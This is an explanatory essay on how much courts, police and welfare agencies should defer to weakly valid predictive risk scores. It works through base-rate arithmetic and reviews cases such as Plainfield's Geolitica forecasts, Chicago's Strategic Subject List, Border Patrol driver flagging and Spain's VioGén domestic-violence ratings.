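# Institutional reliance on weak AI predictions and how much to defer to them

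## What makes a prediction weak, and what deference means

Predictive risk assessment uses statistical models to estimate how likely a person or place is to have some future outcome, so that an official can act on the estimate. Judges receive scores for how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, child protection agencies score the families named in hotline calls, police commanders get maps of where crime is likely, and lenders and employers rank applicants. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment by judges and parole boards, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that most instruments resemble simple formulas that add up points for things like age and criminal record. They could identify only one deployed system, at Pennsylvania's parole board, that used advanced machine learning.

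Many of these predictions have low validity, meaning that the score is only weakly related to the outcome that matters for the decision. An institution that uses such a prediction has to decide how much its officials should defer to it, that is, how far their decisions should move towards the model's prediction. If a caseworker would have put the risk to a child at 10% but settles on 15% after seeing a score of 30%, she has moved a quarter of the way. Whether that is too much depends on the score's validity and on what else she knows.

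### Ranking, calibration and the base rate

A tool can rank people well and still give wrong probabilities, so researchers measure the two separately. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who went on to have the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

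A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% should have the outcome. Halving every predicted probability would ruin a model's calibration without changing its AUC. A model that assigned everyone the group average would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish high-risk people from low-risk people. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies of criminal justice tools report calibration, which is a problem for a judge who has to read a score as a probability.

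What a flag means also depends on the base rate, which is how common the outcome is among the people the tool scores. Suppose an agency scores 10,000 people, of whom 200 will have the outcome. The tool correctly flags 60% of those 200 and wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 1,960 | 2,080 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 7,840 | 7,920 |
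| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 2,080 people and is right about 120 of them, or 5.8%. This share is the positive predictive value. In general it equals

(catch rate × base rate) ÷ (catch rate × base rate + false-flag rate × (1 − base rate)),

which here is 0.012 ÷ 0.208. An official who treats a flag as a finding of fact will be wrong 94 times in 100.

Yet the tool ranks people fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.78 if the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width. Since 60% of people who will have the outcome and 20% of those who won't score above the cut-off, the curves sit 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09 standard deviations apart. The AUC is then Φ(1.09/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The flag is also informative, since flagged people are nearly three times as likely as average to have the outcome (5.8% against 2%), and the risk among everyone else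 falls to 1%.

The tool's hit rate is low mostly because the outcome is rare. If the same tool were used in a population where 30% of people have the outcome, 56% of its flags would be right, with no change in the AUC. That 30% is roughly the incidence of the main outcomes in a bail trial that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss. A stricter cut-off in the original population would help less. If the agency flagged only 5% of unaffected people, about 11% of flags would be right, but the tool would catch 58 of the 200 affected people instead of 120. Which cut-off is better depends on how bad each kind of error is, so the choice can't be settled by statistics. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the tool classifies 80% of people correctly, while a rule that flags nobody would classify 98% correctly.

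An AUC of 0.78 would be a good result in criminal justice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise three earlier reviews. One covered six pretrial instruments and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Another covered nine sentencing instruments and found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82, though the range narrowed to 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. An older meta-analysis of 68 studies from thirteen countries found average AUCs of 0.66 for general offending, 0.72 for violent offending and 0.74 for sexual offending. With an AUC of 0.66, a tool that wrongly flagged 20% of unaffected people, as in the example, would catch about 80 of the 200 affected people, and about 4% of its flags would be right.

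### The outcome on record and the outcome that matters

All of these figures measure success against whichever event an agency recorded. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but validation studies mostly count re-arrests or new convictions, and the police never learn of many crimes. A re-arrest is a proxy outcome, a recorded event that a model predicts in place of the event of interest.

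Arrests are a flawed proxy for crime because they depend partly on where officers are. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the gap*, describe the resulting loop in predictive policing. A model rates a neighbourhood as high-risk, the police send more officers there, arrests rise whatever the true crime rate, and the new arrests go into the next round of training data. A model in this loop could achieve a respectable AUC at predicting arrests without getting any better at locating crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, because a court can record those however heavily police patrol.

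Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released. When an earlier decision determines whose outcomes anyone can see, statisticians call it the selective labels problem. Released defendants with the same age, charges and record may be a poor guide to how jailed defendants would have behaved, because judges may have jailed people for risk-related reasons that the file doesn't record, such as a gang tattoo. In a 2018 study of bail that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi single out for its care, Kleinberg and colleagues used the court's random assignment of cases to judges. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, and the outcomes of those defendants supply some of the missing data. For people whom even the most lenient judges jail, researchers can only try out different assumptions.

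A model may also perform worse in a new place or at a later time. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues distinguish a change in the mix of people, as when an agency trains a model in one region and uses it in another, from a change in how people's characteristics relate to the outcome, which is harder to correct. A model of unemployment, for example, can become outdated as the labour market changes. When outside researchers tested a widely used sepsis warning model sold by the medical records company Epic, it missed 67% of patients with the condition while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites this case in arguing that agencies which buy a model often cannot rely on the vendor's performance figures. Smaller agencies may lack the data or staff to build their own models.

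### Does it predict, does it beat people, does it help them?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the research on courts by whether the model predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than the people who would otherwise decide alone, and whether those people make better decisions once they have it. The same three questions apply to predictive policing maps and hiring tests. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. A model may predict well above chance and still do worse than an experienced judge, and a model that outperforms the judge does not improve decisions if the judge ignores it.

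For criminal justice tools, the answer to the first question is a qualified yes, given the AUCs above. Results on the second are mixed. Kleinberg and colleagues built a machine learning model and simulated letting it make bail decisions. They estimated that it could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9%. That model was built for research, whereas many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor points score. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared this score with judges and found that its recommendations had a higher error rate and were unnecessarily harsh.

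On the third question, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Results elsewhere vary. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. They also describe a pilot in which an employment service gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

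### Why many life outcomes resist prediction

The Fragile Families Challenge was an unusually fair test of whether better data and methods would fix weak predictive tools. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the challenge, which drew on a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades and grit (a measure of perseverance), and the household's material hardship, eviction, job loss and participation in job training. They could see the outcomes for half the families. The organisers kept the other half for scoring, so nobody could succeed by fitting quirks of the data.

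The organisers scored valid entries from 160 teams by R², where 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 is perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or a close proxy. Although the teams used very different methods, their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they tended to be wrong about the same families.

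Six outcomes is a small sample, but Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, have since run thousands of models on each of 484 outcomes from the same family study. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average, and the median gain over a single-variable regression was 0.01. Height, weight and whether the parents were married were among the few outcomes the models predicted well.

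It is uncertain how far this applies to the tools agencies use. Agencies often predict weeks or months ahead, while the predictions in the family study were for six years ahead, and agencies usually have records on far more people. But they tend to know much less about each person, and they must apply their models to later years than their data covers.

A tool with a low R² can still rank people usefully. In the flagging example, assigning each flagged person a risk of 5.8% and everyone else a risk of 1% gives an R² of only about 0.02, even though a flag nearly triples the estimated risk. When an outcome is rare, any realistic tool leaves most of the variation between people unexplained. The results from the family study are therefore a good reason to distrust confident statements about individuals, but a weaker reason to discard every score.

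Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to ask what the models had missed. They split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

Here X stands for everything recorded about a person, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the prediction. The first term, irreducible error, is the spread of outcomes among people with identical records. No algorithm can shrink it without new information. The second term, learning error, is the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for people with the same record. More cases or better methods can narrow it.

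The interviews found many examples of the first kind. A boy called Charles (a pseudonym) attended an online school and usually did well when he worked at the dining-room table, where his parents could watch him. In the term for which his grades were predicted, he was working in the basement, where he often played video games, and he reported a grade average of 1.75 against a prediction of 3.15. His mother put a stop to this, and his grades recovered. A survey at age nine could not have recorded that he would later work in the basement. Collecting more variables would capture some other missing facts, such as a helpful neighbour or a wealthy mentor, but each added variable multiplies the number of possible records and makes the averages harder to learn.

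Prediction remains difficult even with larger datasets. In the Netherlands, 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years, and a smaller group of them could use register data on the whole population. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model using register data identified 64% of the people who had a child, and that 55% of the people it picked out had one. Beyond about 100,000 training cases, more data brought little improvement. A fine-tuned language model and a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) did slightly worse than an established method based on decision trees. Sivak and colleagues also estimated a ceiling on accuracy by simulating the chance element in conception and pregnancy. The ceiling was below perfect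 accuracy but well above what anyone achieved, so chance in reproduction explains only part of the shortfall.

Newer methods may be somewhat more accurate. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model trained further on life histories written out as text, which outperformed traditional models across 18 prediction tasks with data on about 65,000 people. But a model can outperform a weak baseline and still make weak predictions, so an agency would still need to know how accurate the model is for its own decision.

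### Why a weak formula may still deserve weight

None of this shows that officials should ignore weak scores, because the alternative is usually an official's own prediction, and people also find the same life outcomes hard to predict. Psychologists have compared expert judgment with formulas since 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book on "clinical" prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts of a case, and "statistical" prediction, in which a formula combines them. In all but one of the roughly 20 studies the book covered, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. By 1996 there were 136 such studies. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) found the formula almost invariably equal or superior across a wide range of outcomes.

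In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were only about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of studies, and experts were in 6% to 16%. In many of the remaining studies the two were similarly accurate, which still favours the formula where it is cheaper and more consistent.

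Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that even "improper" models, whose weights had not been fitted to the data, could outdo expert intuition at predicting a number from other numbers. Giving every standardised variable the same weight worked well. The expert contributes by knowing which facts matter and in which direction. A formula then combines those facts the same way every time, whereas a person weighs them differently from case to case and is swayed by irrelevant cues. As evidence of this in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite bail data studied by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk.

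An expert may know something that a formula leaves out. Meehl's own example was a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which experts saw a formula's answer and could depart from it. The experts generally did worse than if they had always followed the formula, because they found too many exceptions. When both judgements carry some information, the weight each should get depends on how accurate each one is and how far their errors overlap.

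This research has limits as a guide for public agencies. It compares accuracy at predicting a recorded outcome, so a formula that predicts arrests more accurately may not predict crime more accurately. An average over many studies also may not apply to the particular product a county has bought.

### Too much weight and too little

Overreliance means giving a prediction more weight than its validity justifies relative to the other information available. A mediocre score may therefore deserve heavy weight from a call screener who has two minutes and little information on file, but none from a caseworker who has visited the family ten times.

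Automation bias is the narrower failing of following a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both forms in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Their participants monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and the other instruments were always correct. When the aid failed to announce an event, participants who had it were more likely to miss the event than those without it. When it recommended a wrong action, many complied even though the instruments in front of them contradicted it. Judges and caseworkers almost never have a perfect source to check against, as these participants did, so the experiment shows that the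 bias exists but not how common it is in public offices.

The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means giving a model too little weight, often after seeing it make mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In their experiments, people chose whether to tie a cash bonus to a model's forecasts or to a human's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

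These failings are hard to tell apart in a real agency. An official who agrees with 95% of scores may be deferring to all of them or may have reached the same view unaided in most cases, while one who overrides half may be averse to the tool or may often know decisive facts that it doesn't take into account. A researcher needs to know what the official would have decided without the score, and whether the score moved the decision closer to the right one. Good studies cover only a handful of tools. In American courts, where researchers have come close to this standard, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find frequent overrides and no evidence of overreliance by judges, and in Virginia the sentencing tool's influence shrank over time.

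## Crime forecasts in Plainfield and Chicago

Police forecasts are either place-based, marking where crime is likely, or person-based, ranking individuals by their risk of committing a crime or becoming a victim of one. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) traces the popularity of crime forecasting to the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working on it with federal officials. Plainfield, a New Jersey city of about 54,000 people, bought place-based forecasts, while Chicago's police scored individuals. Outsiders later checked how accurate Plainfield's forecasts were and what Chicago's scoring achieved.

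### How Geolitica made a forecast

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, sold software that took in a department's crime reports and listed the places where particular crimes were most likely that day. Its founders had adapted a model from earthquake research. In a version that they and colleagues published in 2015, the expected rate of crime in one square of the map at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

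Here μ is the square's long-run rate and the tᵢ are the times of earlier crimes there. Each crime raises the expected rate for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. θ sets the size of the increase, and ω sets how quickly it fades. The software then ranks the squares by expected rate and lists the highest. Geolitica's commercial code isn't public, so the product may have differed in detail.

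In Plainfield, the software issued 80 predictions a day. Each covered a square about 500 feet on a side, a police shift, and one of four types of crime: burglary, vehicle theft, gun crime, or a combined category of robbery and aggravated assault.

### Better than chance, and still no use

*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) compared Geolitica's predictions for 25 February to 18 December 2018 with Plainfield's crime reports. The Markup had found the predictions on an unsecured server. A prediction counted as correct if someone reported a crime of the right type, in the box, during the shift. The Markup enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, which favoured the software. It also left out 129 predictions because an officer had visited the box. Fewer than 100 of the remaining 23,631 were correct. The success rate was 0.6% for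 robbery or aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

The Markup called this "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map", but did not calculate how often random predictions would be right. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or 465 squares measuring 600 feet on each side. The 297 days contain about 634 periods of 11 hours and 15 minutes, the length of a shift, which makes about 295,000 combinations of place and time. Plainfield had 139 reported robberies and aggravated assaults, so a random prediction of that type would be right roughly 0.05% of the time.

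| Predicted crime | Reported crimes | Predictions | Hit rate | Random hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 139 | 5,722 | 0.56% | 0.05% |
| Burglary | 116 | 10,141 | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| All four types | 336 | 23,631 | under 0.42% | 0.03–0.04% |

For robbery and assault, the software did about twelve times better than chance, so "slightly" understates the result. Some correct predictions covered the same crime, but even counting each crime once, the software predicted 20, while random boxes would have predicted two or three. The burglary result is much weaker. The software predicted eight burglaries, compared with four expected by chance, and luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

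Random placement is also too weak a baseline, because crime is concentrated in certain places and any police officer knows roughly where they are. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of reported crime over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of the city's blocks. If crime in Plainfield were equally concentrated, boxes placed at random within the worst 4.5% of the city would do eleven times better than chance. For robbery and assault, their success rate would be 0.52%, almost the same as Geolitica's, using only a map of old crimes. This estimate somewhat overstates how well such a map would do, because researchers identified Seattle's worst blocks after the fact. But it fits what officers in Elgin, Illinois, told their police chief, Ana Lalley, who wrote a thesis on her department's experience with the software. Many believed they could make similar predictions from their own experience.

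The forecasts were useless for patrol because violent crime is rare in any one small box. At a hit rate of 0.56%, a department would have to guard 179 boxes, each for a whole shift, to be present for one robbery or assault. But the visits in Plainfield's records lasted about 20 minutes on average, and an officer would need to make about 6,000 visits of that length to be present for one such crime. Also, 119 of the city's 139 robberies and assaults happened outside the predicted boxes and times, so an officer following the forecasts would miss most of them.

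The forecasts would still be poor if unreported crimes were counted. The Markup cites a federal report that found that 41% of victims of violent crime had gone to the police. If the software predicted the unreported crimes equally well, its true hit rate for robbery and assault would be about 1.4%. A city with a higher base rate of crime might get better results. Geolitica itself warned Elgin, which has about twice Plainfield's population, that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

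Geolitica did not respond to the findings. It had long argued that patrols deter crime. If so, a good forecast would look wrong whenever officers acted on it. That makes forecasts hard to judge in a department that follows them, but it can't explain Plainfield's results, because officers visited only 129 of 23,760 boxes. Officials told The Markup that even those visits were coincidences. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," said Captain David Guarino. A retired sergeant, however, wrote in a testimonial on Geolitica's website that he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. The visit records support Guarino's account. Plainfield's officers gave the forecasts almost no weight, which was about right for deciding where to patrol.

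### Chicago's list of people

The Chicago police introduced the Strategic Subject List in 2013 to reduce gun violence. The first version, built by the Illinois Institute of Technology, estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated it for the research organisation RAND.

For each person, the model counted how many people arrested with him later became homicide victims, and how many homicide victims were one step further away, as co-arrestees of his co-arrestees. It counted links over five years and gave recent ones more weight. The estimated risk followed a quadratic curve, so each extra link added more than the last. For some people with many links, the curve implied odds thousands of times those of the general public. Saunders and colleagues thought such figures probably came from the shape of the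 curve, and the model's builders capped the score at "500+".

Each police district was supposed to receive its 20 highest scorers plus everyone who scored 500 or more. Headquarters then revised the list using its own intelligence, and the final version had 426 people. It left off some people with high scores. The researchers could therefore build a comparison group from them and others with similar links, weighted to resemble the people on the list in age, arrests and contact with police.

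Over the following year, people on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but the police arrested them for shootings more often. Homicides across the city fell by about four a month when the list began, but Saunders and colleagues also found a drop when they entered false start dates, so the decline had begun earlier.

Even if its scores were accurate, the list could not have done much about Chicago's murder rate. Saunders and colleagues note that someone at "very high risk" of homicide might face a risk of 1% a year, which would mean about four deaths a year among the 426 people listed. Chicago had 405 homicides, so preventing all four would have cut the total by 1%. The study did not test the accuracy of the scores, and with so few expected deaths, it had little chance of detecting a modest benefit to the people listed.

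Most commanders also did little with the predictions. The researchers watched 48 presentations at the department's crime strategy meetings, and in 69% of them nobody mentioned the list. Headquarters had told commanders to tailor their own interventions. In seven of the 22 districts, officers sought out the people on the list. In ten, officers were to make contact if they happened to notice someone on it, and the other five districts mixed the two approaches. The researchers doubted that this amounted to a prevention strategy.

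The researchers suggest that the extra arrests may have come from officers who used the list to find suspects after shootings. If so, officers were treating a score for the risk of being killed as a reason for suspicion, and nobody had validated it for that use. But headquarters chose names partly on intelligence that the researchers couldn't see, so it may instead have picked people whom detectives already suspected. Either way, Chicago's police largely ignored the list as a means of prevention.

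The department kept revising the model and eventually scored almost 400,000 people with arrest records. It stopped using the scores in November 2019, while the city's inspector general was examining them. In an advisory published in January 2020, the inspector general criticised unreliable scores, poor training and weak controls on who could see the results. The inspector general also objected that an arrest could raise a person's score even if it had not led to a conviction.

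### Why the departments paid

Federal money helped pay for predictive policing in Chicago. According to the R Street Institute, the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, funded seven agencies to develop predictive models in 2009 and backed trials in Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2011. Digital Trends' *Chicago hasn't yet found an effective tech tool for cutting murder rate* reports that the 2013 grant to Chicago's police was $2 million. A department that turned down the grant could not have spent that money on something else. Plainfield's contract cost $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for a second, which was small enough to renew without much scrutiny. Guarino said afterwards that the money might have done more good in the department's youth mentoring programme.

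Officials and vendors also made strong claims before anyone had tested the tools. In 2014 the commander in charge of Chicago's list said, "This is about saving lives", according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Geolitica's website featured the Plainfield sergeant's story of a robbery ten feet from a predicted location. With 80 predictions a day, a department will collect a few stories like that even if the software is inaccurate.

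Neither department appears to have set a benchmark that a forecast had to beat. Without one, a large relative improvement can look like success. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a method that raises the number of future killers it identifies from 1 in 100,000 people to 6. That is a 500% improvement, but the method would still miss nearly all the killers in a typical city. Plainfield had both the predictions and the crime reports, so it could have compared its software with a map of the previous year's crimes at any time, but a news outlet made the first public check almost five years later.

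### What field trials found

A randomised trial avoids the deterrence problem because it compares total crime under different patrol plans rather than judging individual forecasts. In the most favourable trial, Geolitica's founders and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned the days on which Los Angeles police patrolled boxes chosen by the algorithm or by crime analysts. In Los Angeles and in a comparison in Kent, England, the algorithm's boxes captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' boxes. The researchers estimated that patrolling the algorithm's boxes cut crime by an average of 7.4%, and they found no significant effect for the analysts' boxes. Crime analysts are a more demanding comparison than randomly chosen boxes, but the people who ran the trial had a financial interest in the product.

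The Shreveport trial compared forecasts with ordinary hot-spot mapping and found no reduction in property crime. Saunders and colleagues list several possible reasons, including that the trial was too small to detect an effect and that districts did not carry out the plan.

*The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* (Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021) compared different police responses to crime forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned 20 police districts to one of four conditions: marked cars in the predicted squares, unmarked cars there, telling officers about the squares, or business as usual. Property crime was 31% lower than expected in the squares with marked cars, but the counts were so low that the difference was not statistically significant. The other responses made no meaningful difference. Even the marked cars' effect was probably too small to change crime across a district.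 Since the control districts received no extra patrols, the trial also couldn't show whether patrolling the forecast squares worked better than patrolling squares chosen from an old crime map.

The R Street Institute notes that hot spot policing, which sends officers to places with a lot of past crime, has some of the strongest evidence in criminology. A forecast can therefore look effective merely because it sends officers to known hot spots. The trials do not show whether the additional modelling is worth paying for, and the answer may be different for a department in a large city than for one in Plainfield.

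### Flagging drivers

By 2026 the US Border Patrol was using predictions to select individual drivers for police to stop. According to *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, cameras record number plates on roads across the country, and an algorithm flags vehicles whose origin, destination or route seems unusual, such as a quick trip to the border region and back. Agents may then tip off local police, who find some other legal reason to pull the driver over.

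Cox (2026), in *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits*, found that some Border Patrol teams also analyse financial activity. One such team prompted an officer to stop Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana. The officer cited an obstructed number plate. Olson was carrying cannabis and was charged with driving under the influence and possession with intent to distribute.

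Nobody outside the agency can say how often the flags are right. One former agent told Tau and Burke that the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone. The agency says strict policies govern its use of plate readers, but it will not discuss operations, citing national security.

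Court cases are a poor guide to how often flags are right. Olson learned why police had stopped him because prosecutors had to disclose documents to his defence. A driver whom police search and release may never find out about the flag, so successful flags probably appear in public records more often than failed ones. Officers also obscure the link between flags and stops. Joel Babb, a Texas deputy, testified that he writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" in reports when a stop began with another agency's tip.

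Babb stopped Alek Schott near San Antonio in 2022 after Border Patrol agents noticed Schott's overnight business trip to a town near the border. Deputies held him for more than an hour and searched his truck, but found nothing. Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026) reports that Babb told him this is what happens "nine times out of ten". It was an offhand remark about searches in general. Even if we take it literally, to mean that one search in ten finds something, we can learn little from it about the algorithm without a figure for cars that nobody flagged.

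In September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County, Babb's employer, liable for violating drivers' constitutional rights, without having to decide whether the algorithm worked. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the verdict depended on evidence that Schott had not committed the stated traffic violation and that the stop reflected a county policy or custom.

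It is also unclear whether the case shows overreliance on a prediction. Babb knew little about how the federal agents produced their tips ("they have a lot of toys over there", he testified), and he kept looking for evidence after Schott's answers gave him none. But his unit's job was to search cars for drugs and smuggled people, and it might have treated a human informant's tip the same way.

### The European ban

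Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime solely from profiling or from personality traits. Under EU law, profiling includes automated analysis of someone's finances or movements. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. This leaves room for tools that start from a reported offence, such as the one Spanish police use to rate domestic violence cases.

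The word "solely" could exempt a system that adds a few other facts to a profile, or one in which an official makes a real assessment of his own. The ban also concerns the risk of offending, so it might not have covered the first version of Chicago's list, which predicted who would be killed. It generally doesn't cover forecasts about places either, so a European police force could still lawfully buy software like Plainfield's.

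## Spain's domestic violence ratings and experiments on Dutch officials

Spanish police appear to follow the predictions of a system called VioGén in most cases, whereas police in Plainfield and Chicago mostly ignored theirs. VioGén rates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again after someone reports him, and officers reportedly keep its rating in about 95% of cases. Spain's interior ministry launched the system in 2007, and it covers the whole country except Catalonia and the Basque Country.

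### From 35 questions to a rating

An officer interviews the woman, checks other sources and marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The indicators cover the history of violence, the man, the woman's vulnerability, any children and aggravating circumstances. The software adds up points, weighting some indicators more than others, and converts the total into a rating. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, gives the cut-offs for an earlier version of the form. A total of up to 9.35 meant "negligible" risk (*no apreciado*). Risk was low above 9.35, medium above 21.89, high above 34.72 and extreme above 45.28.

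The developers wanted few women in the lowest-risk group to suffer another attack and most of the most serious cases to get high ratings. They also sized the groups to fit the resources available for protection, so a low rating partly reflects how many women the police can protect. In their book *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, the developers defend tolerating many false alarms, arguing that extra protection for a woman need not restrict the rights of the man she has reported.

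Each rating brings a set of protective measures. The table combines Eticas's figures on active cases with details from The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

| Rating | Share of active cases, 2021 | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 45.3% | Mainly follow-up calls |
| Low | 41.8% | Mainly follow-up calls |
| Medium | 12.0% | More than calls, rising with the rating |
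| High | 0.8% | Patrols, monitoring of the man's movements |
| Extreme | 0.02% | Round-the-clock surveillance |

The rating is a default recommendation, meaning that it takes effect unless an officer overrides it. Officers can raise it but cannot lower it.

### How well the ratings predict

The published validity figures come mostly from people who work on the system. *Intimate Partner Homicide Risk Assessment by Police in Spain* (López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.64 for predicting repeat violence with the current form, which is close to the average for tools that predict general offending. At the paper's cut-off, the form flagged 82% of women who reported another attack and 66% of those who didn't. Of the women it flagged, 17% reported another attack, compared with 8% of those it didn't flag.

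Those figures imply a base rate of about 14%. A flag raises the estimated risk only from 14% to 17%, while no flag nearly halves it. The five ratings give more information than a single cut-off. According to interior ministry figures, 8% of women with a negligible rating and 14% with a low rating reported further harm. López-Ossorio and colleagues put the share at 54% for the two highest ratings, which very few women receive.

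The ratings' true validity could be higher or lower than measured. If protection prevents an attack, a correct high rating looks wrong, just as patrols can make a correct crime forecast look wrong. A woman may also be too frightened to report another attack.

Since 2019 a second formula has estimated the risk of homicide. López-Ossorio and colleagues built it from 159 homicides and 2,000 other cases, and report an AUC of 0.80. It caught 84% of homicides, wrongly flagged 40% of other cases, and was right in 19% of its flags. That last figure holds only in a sample where about one case in ten was a homicide. According to the ministry, partners or former partners have killed about 0.03% of the women in the system. At that base rate, the share of correct flags would be

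(0.84 × 0.0003) ÷ (0.84 × 0.0003 + 0.40 × 0.9997) ≈ 0.0006,

or about one in 1,600. The AUC may also be too high. Only 28% of the murdered women in the sample had reported the man before, so for most of the others professionals filled in the form after the death, using information from fatality reviews.

### Deaths after low ratings

Partners or former partners killed 990 women in Spain between 2007 and 2024, according to ministry figures given to The New York Times. VioGén had rated 247 of them. The ministry would not disclose their ratings, so the newspaper used judicial reviews that gave ratings for 98 murdered women. VioGén had rated 55 of these women as negligible or low risk.

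However, most women in the system have negligible or low ratings. In 2024 the share was 83% of active cases, and it was higher in earlier years, according to Eticas's figures. If the ratings were unrelated to homicide, at least 81 of the 98 women killed should have had a negligible or low one. Men appear to have killed women with higher ratings at nearly four times the rate of the rest, even though those women received more protection. This comparison is rough, because police re-rate active cases over time and the deaths span more than a decade.

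The ministry replied that homicide is too rare to predict accurately, that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner. It also said that VioGén's role in reducing violence was an "incontestable fact", pointing to a fall in repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. But other changes over those 17 years could explain the fall, such as changes in policing or in which women come forward. Eticas cites researchers who note that legal and ethical objections rule out a control group. Juanjo Medina, a researcher at the University of Seville who has studied the system, told the newspaper that its effectiveness remains unclear.

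VioGén rated Lobna Hemid's risk as low after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in January 2022. A police report noted that she was tired and wanted to end the interview, and her neighbours said no officer had questioned them. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The police had gathered little information, so the officer who accepted the rating may have had little evidence against it.

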